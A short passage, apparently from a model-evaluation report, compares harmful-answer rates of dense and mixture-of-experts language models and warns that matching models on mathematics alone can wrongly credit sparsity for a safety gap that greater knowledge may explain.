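The dense line gives 15.4% harmful answers for a 9B model and 10.7% for a 28B one. The MoE is therefore safer than the 9B dense model, which matches it on mathematics, and about as safe as the 28B one, which matches it on knowledge. An evaluator who matched the models only on mathematics would attribute the difference in safety to sparsity, though the MoE's greater knowledge could explain it.
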